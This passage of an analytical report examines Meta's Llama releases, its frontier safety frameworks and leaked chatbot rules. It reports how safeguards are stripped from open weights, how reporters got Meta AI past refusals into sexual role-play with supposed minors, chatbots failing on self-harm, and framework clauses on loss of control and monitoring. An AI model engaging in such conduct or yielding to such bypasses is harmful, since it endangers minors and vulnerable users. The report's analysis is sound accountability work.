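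Meta also tested how often Llama 3 broke its safety rules, using more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability. It admitted that outsiders could not reproduce the results because the tests were internal, and it withheld the names of the rival models it compared.

### Llama 4

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. By then it had a written policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release. The Llama 4 model card covers tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child safety, and concludes that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It describes the tests in general terms, without participant numbers or scores. Meta had published a long research paper for Llama 3 but published no comparable one with Llama 4.

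Meta's safety disclosures improved from Llama 1 to Llama 3.1 as its free cash flow rose. It then disclosed less about the safety of Llama 4 than about Llama 3.1, even though Llama 4 came out just after the year of Meta's highest free cash flow. Four releases are too few for either pattern to be good evidence about the effect of money. They do show that Meta knew how to write a detailed safety account and could afford to, but chose not to for Llama 4.

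### Why Meta can't undo a release

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, correct a fault or switch the model off, but once it publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over the copies other people hold. Researchers have repeatedly found that people with a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should therefore consider what the model could do without those safeguards.

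An invented example shows how much this raises the standard of evidence. Suppose a model does 10 units of good a month if its developer hosts it, and 15 if the developer publishes the weights, because more people can use and adapt it. With probability *p*, it also does 100 units of harm a month, which becomes known after the first month. A developer hosting the model would then switch it off, but published copies would stay in use for two years.

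If the model is harmless, publishing does 120 more units of good than hosting over the two years. If it is harmful, publishing leaves the world 1,950 units worse off than hosting. So publishing is better on average only when 120(1 − *p*) is greater than 1,950*p*, or when *p* is below about 6%. If a host couldn't switch its model off either, publishing would be better at any value of *p*.

The example's numbers are arbitrary, but the direction of its result doesn't depend on them. A study that can detect only large effects might be enough for a hosted model, because the developer can keep monitoring it and make changes, but it is much weaker support for a permanent release. The example leaves out the possibility that an equally capable open model already exists, which would help Meta's case because most of the harm would then happen anyway.

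### Documented misuse

The most serious reports of misuse came in November 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper in which six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool that gathered and processed intelligence and answered military questions. The researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

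In one paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. Another paper was about "intelligence policing", in which Llama helped police process large amounts of data.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. Its licence prohibited military uses, but Pomfret and Pang pointed out that the company had few ways to enforce this on a public model. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that Meta loosened the rule that same month for American government agencies.

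Llama's contribution is harder to judge. The ChatBIT researchers added only about 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments that go into most models. Pineau meant that the result was probably unimpressive, but it also follows that nearly all of ChatBIT's general ability came from Llama.

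That ability was modest. Reuters, where Pomfret and Pang worked, could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. The researchers also had alternatives to Llama. Wan and colleagues tested models on simulated phishing, in which the model tries to trick a person into giving up secrets. An automated judge rated Qwen 2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, significantly more successful than Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese military would probably have had a tool like ChatBIT without Meta, perhaps a few months later.

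Pomfret and Pang named the model as Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out. It is therefore unclear which model the researchers used, and this affects Meta's responsibility. If it was Llama 2, they broke the terms of a model that Meta had deliberately released to the public, whereas they may have relied on the leak if it was the first Llama.

None of these cases came close to being a catastrophe. This is some evidence that the early Llama models were not very dangerous, but it is weaker than it seems, because Meta can't see what people do with their own copies and a fraudster who uses Llama to write messages has no reason to disclose it.

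### Zuckerberg's reasons for openness

Zuckerberg made his main case in July 2024, in an open letter called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", which came out with Llama 3.1. (The term "open source" is itself in dispute. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, rejected it for Llama 2 because the licence restricts how people may use the model.)

In the letter, Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because many more people can examine them, and that wide access would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. He thought deliberate misuse should be judged against what a person could quickly find through a search engine, and that large institutions with more computing power would be able to hold off small groups of bad actors. He also argued that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

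A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing in a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, that Meta would have to choose carefully what to open (Fortune, 2025). On August 10, 2026, he promised in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, to resume "releasing some open source models soon". Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, the same day, and Fortune (2026) reported that it planned to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

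The 2026 essay relies much more heavily on a balance-of-power argument than the 2024 letter did. Zuckerberg wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. He argued likewise that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had such a system, they would use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. He considered the most dangerous course to be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

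Some of Meta's usual opponents accept part of this argument. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but agreed that open AI is vital to preventing a few oligarchs from controlling everything. The senators who criticized the first Llama release also acknowledged that open access can help outsiders find and fix faults.

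The argument about hacking is the strongest part of the essay, but it depends on defenders acting about as fast as attackers. Zuckerberg noted that open-source software is secure partly because people can easily upgrade to the latest version. Someone protecting a hospital's computers wants the upgrade, but someone attacking them with a downloaded model will keep the old version if it is less restricted. Fixing a model after release protects its honest users much better than it protects everyone else.

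The argument works less well for biology, where attack and defence take different skills, and giving everyone expert help with biology doesn't give them a vaccine. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, since he proposed other measures for biological risk, such as controlling dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster. Governments would have to take most of these measures, and Meta can't count on them to do so before it publishes a model.

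He also wrote that there are few precedents for judging biological risk, and that if harmful examples begin to appear "we should adjust our strategy". That would be a reasonable plan for a hosted model, but with open weights the adjustment would apply only to the next model.

Hardware requirements also limited access to the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. The full version was too big for the memory of one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so Meta ran it on two, although a compressed version needed only one. Universities and companies could rent such machines, but most individuals could run only the smaller models. The same limit applied to criminals working alone, so it somewhat reduced both the benefits and the dangers of the largest model.

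### Evidence on marginal risk

Much of the dispute is about what to compare an open model with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued for judging marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. A study of marginal risk should identify a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then measure what open models add and how easily society could defend against the added risk. The paper found that most research on misuse had left out some of these steps, and that the evidence was too thin to say how large the marginal risk was.

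The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, came to a similar view in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence at the time either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out needing restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act.

Meta's supporters can fairly cite both works against an immediate ban. But neither found that the risk was low, and critics can reply that a company making an irreversible decision should not treat missing evidence as reassurance. Both arguments are reasonable. A government should have to show that something is harmful before banning it, but a developer might be expected to show that an irreversible step is reasonably safe before taking it, especially if it can easily afford the studies.

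Meta's comparison was flawed because it included closed models. Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than "public and closed-source alternatives", including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. But OpenAI could monitor GPT-4 Turbo and cut off anyone who misused it. An equally capable model without those controls is more dangerous, so the fair comparison is with other open models. Llama 3.1 passes this test on phishing, because Qwen 2, another open model, did better. On small software-hacking puzzles, Llama 3.1 beat every other model tested, open or closed, and scored more than 20% higher than GPT-4 Turbo. They were far simpler than real programs, so this probably made little practical difference, but on these puzzles Meta extended what people could do with open weights.

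Comparing each release with the models already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more capable than the best one available, each release adds little risk, but the total may be large after ten releases, even though no developer did anything that looked reckless. A developer could avoid this by setting a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, whatever others have released, but stopping at that limit would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that continued.

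Results like Meta's also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Llama could not exploit any weakness in the ransomware test. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared. The 2024 tests support releasing the models that Meta tested, but they provide almost no evidence about releasing a much stronger one now.

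### Whether advertising money paid for openness

Zuckerberg connected Llama's openness to Meta's finances. He wrote in 2024 that Meta's business was not selling access to AI models, so giving Llama away would not reduce its income or leave it with less money for research, the way it would for companies that sell closed models. Fortune explained that if those companies published their models, rivals could copy and adapt them and then compete with the companies that paid to train them.

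The costs make this plausible. Touvron and colleagues reported that training Llama 2 took about 3.3 million hours of chip time. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is under $7 million, which many start-ups could have paid. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405-billion-parameter model took almost fifty times as much computing as the largest Llama 2. Amodei said in July 2024 that training a model cost about $100 million, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*. That was about 0.2% of Meta's free cash flow for the year. It was more than 0.5% of the value of Anthropic, which was then worth $18 billion and had to earn the money back by selling access.

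Open release did not require advertising money, though. Wan and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 with Mixtral, an open model from the French start-up Mistral, and the Llama 2 paper compares Llama 2 with MPT, an open model from the American start-up MosaicML. Both start-ups depended on investors. Giving away a model can be a cheap way for a young company to attract attention and customers. Meta's wealth probably mattered most in how large a model it could give away.

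Meta could afford to give Llama away, but it also had several commercial reasons to do so. Zuckerberg has long resented the rules and fees that Apple imposes on Meta's apps, and he called this a major reason for building AI that no competitor could control. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one also limits what companies such as OpenAI can charge, while Meta still earns its money from advertising and gets cheaper AI for its own apps. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) describes sceptics who thought Meta had come late to AI and was using free access to disrupt a field that others led. In 2023, the senators had also written that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

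Because of these motives, Meta would probably have wanted to release Llama even if the safety case had been weaker, which is a good reason to look closely at tests that Meta designed and ran itself. Zuckerberg's safety arguments could still be correct and sincere, since a policy can benefit both a company and the public.

On this reading, advertising profits gave Meta more options, and it chose among them for strategic reasons. This is roughly what Jensen's free cash flow theory would predict. A company that needed to sell access to its best model would have kept the weights private to protect that revenue, and so would have remained able to monitor the model and switch it off. In this one respect, financial need can make a developer's conduct safer. Those who support open release will see Meta's freedom to do it as a benefit of its wealth, but even they have little reason to defend the thin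 testing of Llama 1 or the sparse reporting on Llama 4.

The timing of Zuckerberg's changes of mind about openness suggests that cash was not the main influence. He became more cautious in July 2025, when Meta had plenty of spare cash. In August 2026, in a quarter when free cash flow was negative, he promised to resume open releases. If Meta had been open mainly because it had money to spare, he should have become cautious in 2026 instead.

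## Meta's published framework for catastrophic risk

On February 3, 2025, two months before Llama 4 came out, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which describes what would make one of its models too dangerous to release. It is a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies promised to publish AI safety frameworks, and four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the deadline as the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit opened.

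Some signatories did worse than Meta. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of safety frameworks, lists six signatories that had published none, including the French start-up Mistral. Still, Meta could have afforded to write a framework years earlier, but it wrote one when a public deadline arrived.

### How the 2025 framework rated a model

Meta (2025) began with six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. Three involved computer crime: breaking into a well-protected company network without human help, exploiting unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them, and committing fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three involved chemical and biological weapons, ranging from known weapons in the hands of people with little skill to new biological weapons made by well-funded experts. An outcome qualified only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible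 with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible.

For each outcome, Meta described at least one threat scenario, a way someone might cause it. It then listed the enabling capabilities, the things a model would have to be able to do. In the scenario for software flaws, a model finds and exploits weaknesses that would take human experts a month or more to find, and does so for much less than criminals charge for the service. The enabling capability is the ability to do this reliably in large, real programs.

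Meta compared the test results with three risk thresholds, which are levels of danger that each require a stated response:

- A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the setting where it planned to use the model. Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts.
- A model was high-risk if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release it, and would limit access to a core research team while trying to bring the risk down.
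- A model was moderate if it gave no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

Suppose Meta trains a model that is very good at programming. Halfway through training, testers give it 20 real programs with serious flaws, and it exploits 3 of them. Meta's experts decide this ability is too weak to matter, and training continues. Near the end of training, the model exploits 14, so Meta runs an uplift study. Security professionals need 30 days to find and exploit a serious flaw without the model, and 12 days with it. Meta would probably call this significant uplift and rate the model's risk as high. It could then release the model only after reducing the risk to moderate, perhaps by training the model to refuse requests to find or exploit flaws.

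Now suppose the model can break popular software by itself in an afternoon. Meta's definition made it critical only if the attack "would not occur without this particular model", so it arguably isn't critical if a rival already sells access to an equally capable model. Read literally, it isn't high-risk either, because Meta reserved that rating for models that do not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta also measured uplift against what people could do with existing resources, including existing AI models, so the measured uplift might be close to zero. The model might therefore be rated moderate, and Meta could publish its weights. Meta might well not have applied its rules this way, but the wording allowed it.

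If no rival had such a model, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to catastrophe. For example, an attacker might still have to strike before the software's maker fixed the flaw. If Meta found such a barrier, it would write a new threat scenario to cover it and retest the model, whose rating could then fall to high. This procedure is defensible, since each scenario covered only one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, but it also let Meta change the threshold after a model had crossed it.

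### Why critics called it thin

Three days after Meta published the framework, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded with *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The group welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised the company for considering only misuse by people when experts expected AI agents to become a major trend. It also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether Meta's model would still count if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing.

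The group also objected that a model crossed a threshold only if it had all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so a model that helped greatly with one important step might not cross it. This is a fair reading of the critical rating but a little harsh on the framework as a whole, because the high rating could catch such a model.

Meta was also unclear about which models the framework covered. In the introduction, it applied the framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the definitions at the end included only models that exceed them. The narrower definition would probably have excluded all the Llama models, judging by Zuckerberg's own account of them.

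Meta gave no numbers for "significant uplift" or for how well a model had to perform to cause concern. Its footnotes explained that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough and that experts would deliberate over the evidence. This was a reasonable excuse, since Meta's own uplift studies for Llama 3.1 had produced very uncertain results. But outsiders can't easily check a rule without numbers, and Meta gave the final decision to "a leadership team" without naming its members or their positions.

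In the clause most relevant to the question of money, Meta promised to protect critical models from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attached no such condition to high-risk models, the less dangerous category. Meta had just finished a year with $52 billion in free cash flow and could have paid for almost any security measure, but the clause still allowed it to reject one as too expensive.

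Meta's examples of safeguards included fine-tuning, filters to catch misuse, blocking users in certain countries, and releasing a model in stages. Most of these do little once the weights are public, and Meta did not explain how it would make a high-risk model safe enough to publish.

### What changed in April 2026

Meta replaced the framework on April 7, 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also called version 2, which appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026. Meta has promised to update it at least once a year, so the next version is due by April 2027.

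| Clause | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Adds loss of control; lists radiological, nuclear and physical autonomy risks for further study | Fuller |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced (the definitions include only those that exceed them) | Models likely to set a new high in a risk area, or to equal one that Meta has already found dangerous, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Fuller |
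| Test for high risk | Significant uplift towards a scenario | Release could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Slightly stricter |
| Test for critical risk | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Adds models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Stricter |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release"; reduce risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce risk to moderate or lower | Looser label, similar condition |
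| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser |
| Access to critical models | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Vaguer |
| Security for critical models | As far as "commercially practicable" | The same words | None |
| Numerical thresholds | None | Several examples | Fuller |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer |
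| Publication | Plans to keep sharing model cards and papers | Preparedness reports and a model spec | Fuller |
| Staff reports of violations | Not covered | Confidential channel and protection from retaliation | Fuller |

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. It chose to watch for the failure of two safeguards on which many others depend, rather than try to list every disaster that might follow. These safeguards are the ability to test a model properly before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. A model gets closer testing if, for example, it can consistently finish software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can pursue a competing side task without doing the main one noticeably worse.

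In its change log, Meta presented "substantially contribute" as a replacement for "uniquely enable". That exaggerates the change for high-risk models, because the earlier test was significant uplift, which is not very different. Elsewhere, Meta made a bigger improvement that the log leaves out. Version 1.1 included only outcomes that were impossible with existing tools. Version 2 includes outcomes that are impossible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Its cyber scenarios likewise compare costs with a world that has no frontier AI. A rival's equally dangerous model is therefore a much weaker excuse than before. (Meta kept the old comparison in its definition of uplift studies, where the control group may use existing AI models.)

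The numbers also make the cyber rules much easier to check. Meta first gives a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model's chance of at least one success reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and moves on to harder tests. This threshold is sensitive because, if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model reaches it with a success rate of only 13% per attempt (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). The invented model described earlier would then be rated high as soon as it produced one working attack on a critical flaw in popular software, regardless of what rivals were selling.

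Some of the other numbers are surprisingly lenient. In one example, Meta tests a model with BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could help someone make biological weapons. Meta would accept a model that refused or answered safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks on its safeguards, although somebody planning a biological attack needs only a few useful answers. Another example would let a model score as high as 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise the biological standard for more capable models.

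Meta now assumes that an attacker may retrain a model whose weights are open. Before publishing weights, it will train a test copy in the dangerous subject to see how capable the model could become. This fills one of the worst gaps in version 1.1, though Meta left the addition out of the change log.

### Dropping the promise to stop

The change from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" will probably draw the most criticism. The new rule is looser, but by less than those labels imply. Under version 1.1, Meta could resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards. Under version 2, it must have defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also writes that the security a critical model requires is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which seems close to a pause.

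Version 1.1 made stopping the default and required Meta to justify starting again, whereas version 2 gives Meta a way to continue. Its table of thresholds allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The table doesn't define "acceptable", and only later text ties the phrase to a moderate rating. Meta's executives would be interpreting this wording when stopping would cost the company the most.

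Meta announced version 2 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" but did not mention the dropped promise. To Meta's credit, it states plainly in the change log that the promise was dropped. But it gives no reasons there for any of the changes, even though it promises in the same document to provide a justification with updates.

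Naming the decision-makers makes it easier to know whom to blame, but it doesn't make them independent. Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads the laboratory that builds the models. The Director of Alignment and Risk works under him, and either of them can approve a deployment. Staff report violations to both of them and to Meta's internal governance team. Meta says its board oversees regulatory compliance, but gives the board no specific role in deciding whether to release a model.

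Meta also promised a preparedness report for each frontier release, covering the model's risk tests, its safeguards and Meta's reasons for releasing it. Meta announced the first report, for Muse Spark, the day after it adopted version 2. A separate document, the model spec, will describe how Meta intends its models to behave, including that they should accept being shut down. Meta will test each model against the spec and publish the results. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to check.

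### Independent assessments of the text

METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development. In March 2025 it found every element in Meta's framework except a commitment on how often to test. In the December edition, it credited Meta with all nine. Meta's change log shows no revision between those dates, so METR probably read the same text more generously the second time.

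Meta was one of six companies whose frameworks had all nine elements in December. This was a respectable result, but METR checked only whether each element was present. Of the six, only Meta and the Emirati company G42 left out both loss of control and the automation of AI research.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed judging quality as well, with seven criteria and grades from A to F, but did not apply them to Meta. The most detailed scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, which were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided into four equally weighted areas.

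| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta (version 1) | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

All twelve companies scored badly against this standard, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. A company that copied the best clause on each subject from its peers would still have scored only 54%. Meta came fourth, one place behind G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write. Stelling and colleagues considered Meta's threat scenarios the best risk modelling of the twelve. They gave Meta low marks for governance, where only Google DeepMind, Magic and Cohere did worse, and noted that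 outsiders had little part in any stage of its process.

They also singled out Meta as the only company with both a clear commitment to pause development and a clear process for deciding when to do so. They gave it 75% for specifying who could have access to a model at each level of risk. Meta weakened both clauses in version 2. The new version would probably score higher on governance under the same criteria, but it lost some of what had made the first version stand out.

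The scores are not evidence that wealth produces better written policies. Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, all backed by enormous profits, scored between 16% and 21% and averaged 19%. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Magic and Cohere, which relied on investors, scored between 8% and 34% and averaged 20%.

Companies do not necessarily follow their written policies. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Scorecards that also consider conduct can rank companies quite differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

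### The European code and the disclosure laws

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also thought it would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

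Kaplan had some support, since dozens of large European companies had asked the EU to delay parts of the Act. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety. Both rich companies and companies that needed investors accepted it, so money is a poor explanation for Meta's refusal.

The code would have required changes to Meta's framework. METR quotes a provision requiring measurable risk tiers, defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier the model has not reached. Version 1.1 had tiers, but its thresholds weren't measurable in any obvious way. Signatories must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

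Kaplan was right that the code is more specific than the Act, but a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. For its most capable models, it must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The Act requires Meta to publish much less than it must tell regulators, mainly a summary of the material it used to train each model. Meta can disclose most information about dangerous capabilities to the authorities alone.

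California requires more public disclosure. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and, as Stelling and colleagues note, how they manage the risks of using models internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2025 that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its own safety promises, but this is no longer true.

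Meta published version 2 three months after the law took effect. The law defines a frontier model by the same figure as version 2, 10^26 operations. It also counts a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and requires developers to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state. Version 2 has a clause on each of these. The law probably explains much of what Meta added, though it doesn't require a model spec or the numerical examples.

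SB 53's fines are unlikely to deter a company of Meta's size. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. In 2025, Meta generated $1 million of free cash flow about every twelve minutes. On Shavell's reasoning, a fine of that size gives a rich company little reason to take more care, even if it can pay in full. The AI Act allows much larger fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $6 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue.

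### What a thin policy can show about money

Writing a safety framework is very cheap. If Meta had assigned twenty people to the first version for six months, at a generous $1 million a year each, the $10 million total would have been less than two hours of its 2024 free cash flow. A start-up could afford a good framework too, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, while it was relying on investors. A thin framework like Meta's is therefore poor evidence that its developer was short of money.

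The framework is only slightly better evidence against the claim that wealth is enough to produce good safety conduct. Meta had plenty of money and wrote a middling policy, so wealth doesn't guarantee a good one. But a middling policy is a mild failing, and a company with a vague framework could still test its models carefully.

Other motives explain the wording better. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make them vague, and lawyers would probably advise this whatever the company's finances. Meta also wanted to keep releasing its model weights openly. It wrote in the 2025 framework that it intended to do so and that it wanted to avoid "unduly hindering innovation".

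Fear of falling behind is a simpler explanation than a shortage of cash for why Meta and Anthropic both dropped promises to pause development in 2026. A developer that expects to run short of cash might avoid such a promise because a long pause could ruin it, and Meta dropped its promise in April, as its spending on data centres was using up its spare cash. But Meta still had its advertising profits. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February, with a long public explanation. Anthropic announced its $30 billion fundraising round the same month.

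Progress in AI may also have increased what Meta would give up by keeping its promise. When Meta promised in 2025 to stop, it was giving up very little, since by its own account the catastrophic outcomes on its list did "not reflect current capabilities of our models".

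## Leaked chatbot rules and outside tests on conversations with minors

Meta's framework covers disasters that the company thought its models could not yet cause, but teenagers were already using its chatbots. The company's assistant, Meta AI, is part of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and is open to anyone aged 13 or over. Meta has also offered AI characters, which are chatbots with a name, a picture and a personality. Meta made some, and users made others. Many people use them for friendship, romance or emotional support.

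### The leaked standards

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published an investigation of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", told staff and contractors which responses to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

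The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children and to praise a child's looks. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but Meta doesn't officially allow children that young on its platforms, and the rule, at least as Reuters quoted it, didn't cover teenagers.

Other passages also allowed a chatbot to make false claims about a living person if it added a disclaimer, and to argue that one race is less intelligent than another, despite a general ban on hate speech. But it could not encourage crime, give definitive medical, legal or financial advice, or produce nude images of a celebrity. The document covered borderline cases in detail, with separate entries for three slightly different requests for sexualised pictures of the same singer.

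Rules like these affect what counts as a mistake, though they don't make a chatbot flirt with a child. If reviewers mark a flirtatious reply as acceptable, training does nothing to discourage it. The leaked document also states that an acceptable response was not necessarily an ideal one.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors. Meta deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently and said it had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised. Meta declined to release the updated document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted text.

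Three departments approved the document, which makes an honest mistake less likely, though still possible, since someone approving 200 pages can easily miss an example. Journalists had also told Meta months earlier that its chatbots were having sexual conversations with minors, which gave it a strong reason to reread the rules. Internal messages later made public also suggest that the passages matched what Meta was building.

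### Tests of the live chatbots

The earlier warning came from The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 26, 2025). After hearing about concerns among Meta's staff, the Journal's reporters spent several months holding hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and many user-made characters. They posed as people of different ages, and some test accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds.

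Both Meta AI and the user-made characters took part in sexual role-play with supposed minors. Some characters also posed as minors while talking to adults. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but reporters regularly got past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene. Meta's testers had found much the same. An employee wrote that the chatbot would break its rules within a few prompts, even after a user said they were 13.

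Meta called the tests manipulative and so manufactured that they were "hypothetical". But it made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. It also sharply limited explicit conversations in the celebrity voices it had licensed. The Journal found that Meta AI still often continued a sexual scene with a user who said they were underage. The new protection therefore seems to have depended on the age registered to the account, which teenagers can lie about.

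In August, Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, advised that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. It had tested the chatbot with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, using test accounts set to teenage ages on all of Meta's main apps. The tests covered self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and hate speech as well as sex.

Common Sense Media's full assessment, *Meta AI*, found that filtering of sexual content for teenagers was much better after Meta's fixes, although it did not block all explicit role-play. It also missed situations without explicit language, such as a description of a teacher grooming a pupil. The improvement is evidence about cost, because it suggests that Meta could improve its chatbots a lot within months once it tried.

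The results on self-harm were worse. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), which the head of the group's AI programmes gave to a Senate subcommittee, reports that only about one in five conversations that clearly involved suicide or self-harm triggered an appropriate crisis response. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and independently confirmed many of the results. Meta said it had fixed the problems, but Torney's team could still get harmful answers on September 12, four days before he testified.

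Torney also complained about how Meta reacted. His group sent Meta its findings two business days before publication, as it usually does, and heard only from the company's crisis communications team. He said that at other AI companies, product safety staff typically reply. This is a small sign of Meta's priorities, though two days gives a safety team little time to respond.

Some of these failings were common across the industry. In November 2025, Common Sense Media reported on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenage accounts. It concluded that none was safe for mental health support, because all four missed warning signs of conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Meta replied that the tests predated important updates, according to Education Week (2025).

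The romance rule shows more about how wealth affects safety conduct than the missed warning signs do. Recognising an eating disorder from scattered remarks is technically hard, and no developer did it reliably. Deciding whether a chatbot may flirt with a 13-year-old is easy by comparison, so Meta could not blame the rule on the state of the technology.

### How often real minors were affected

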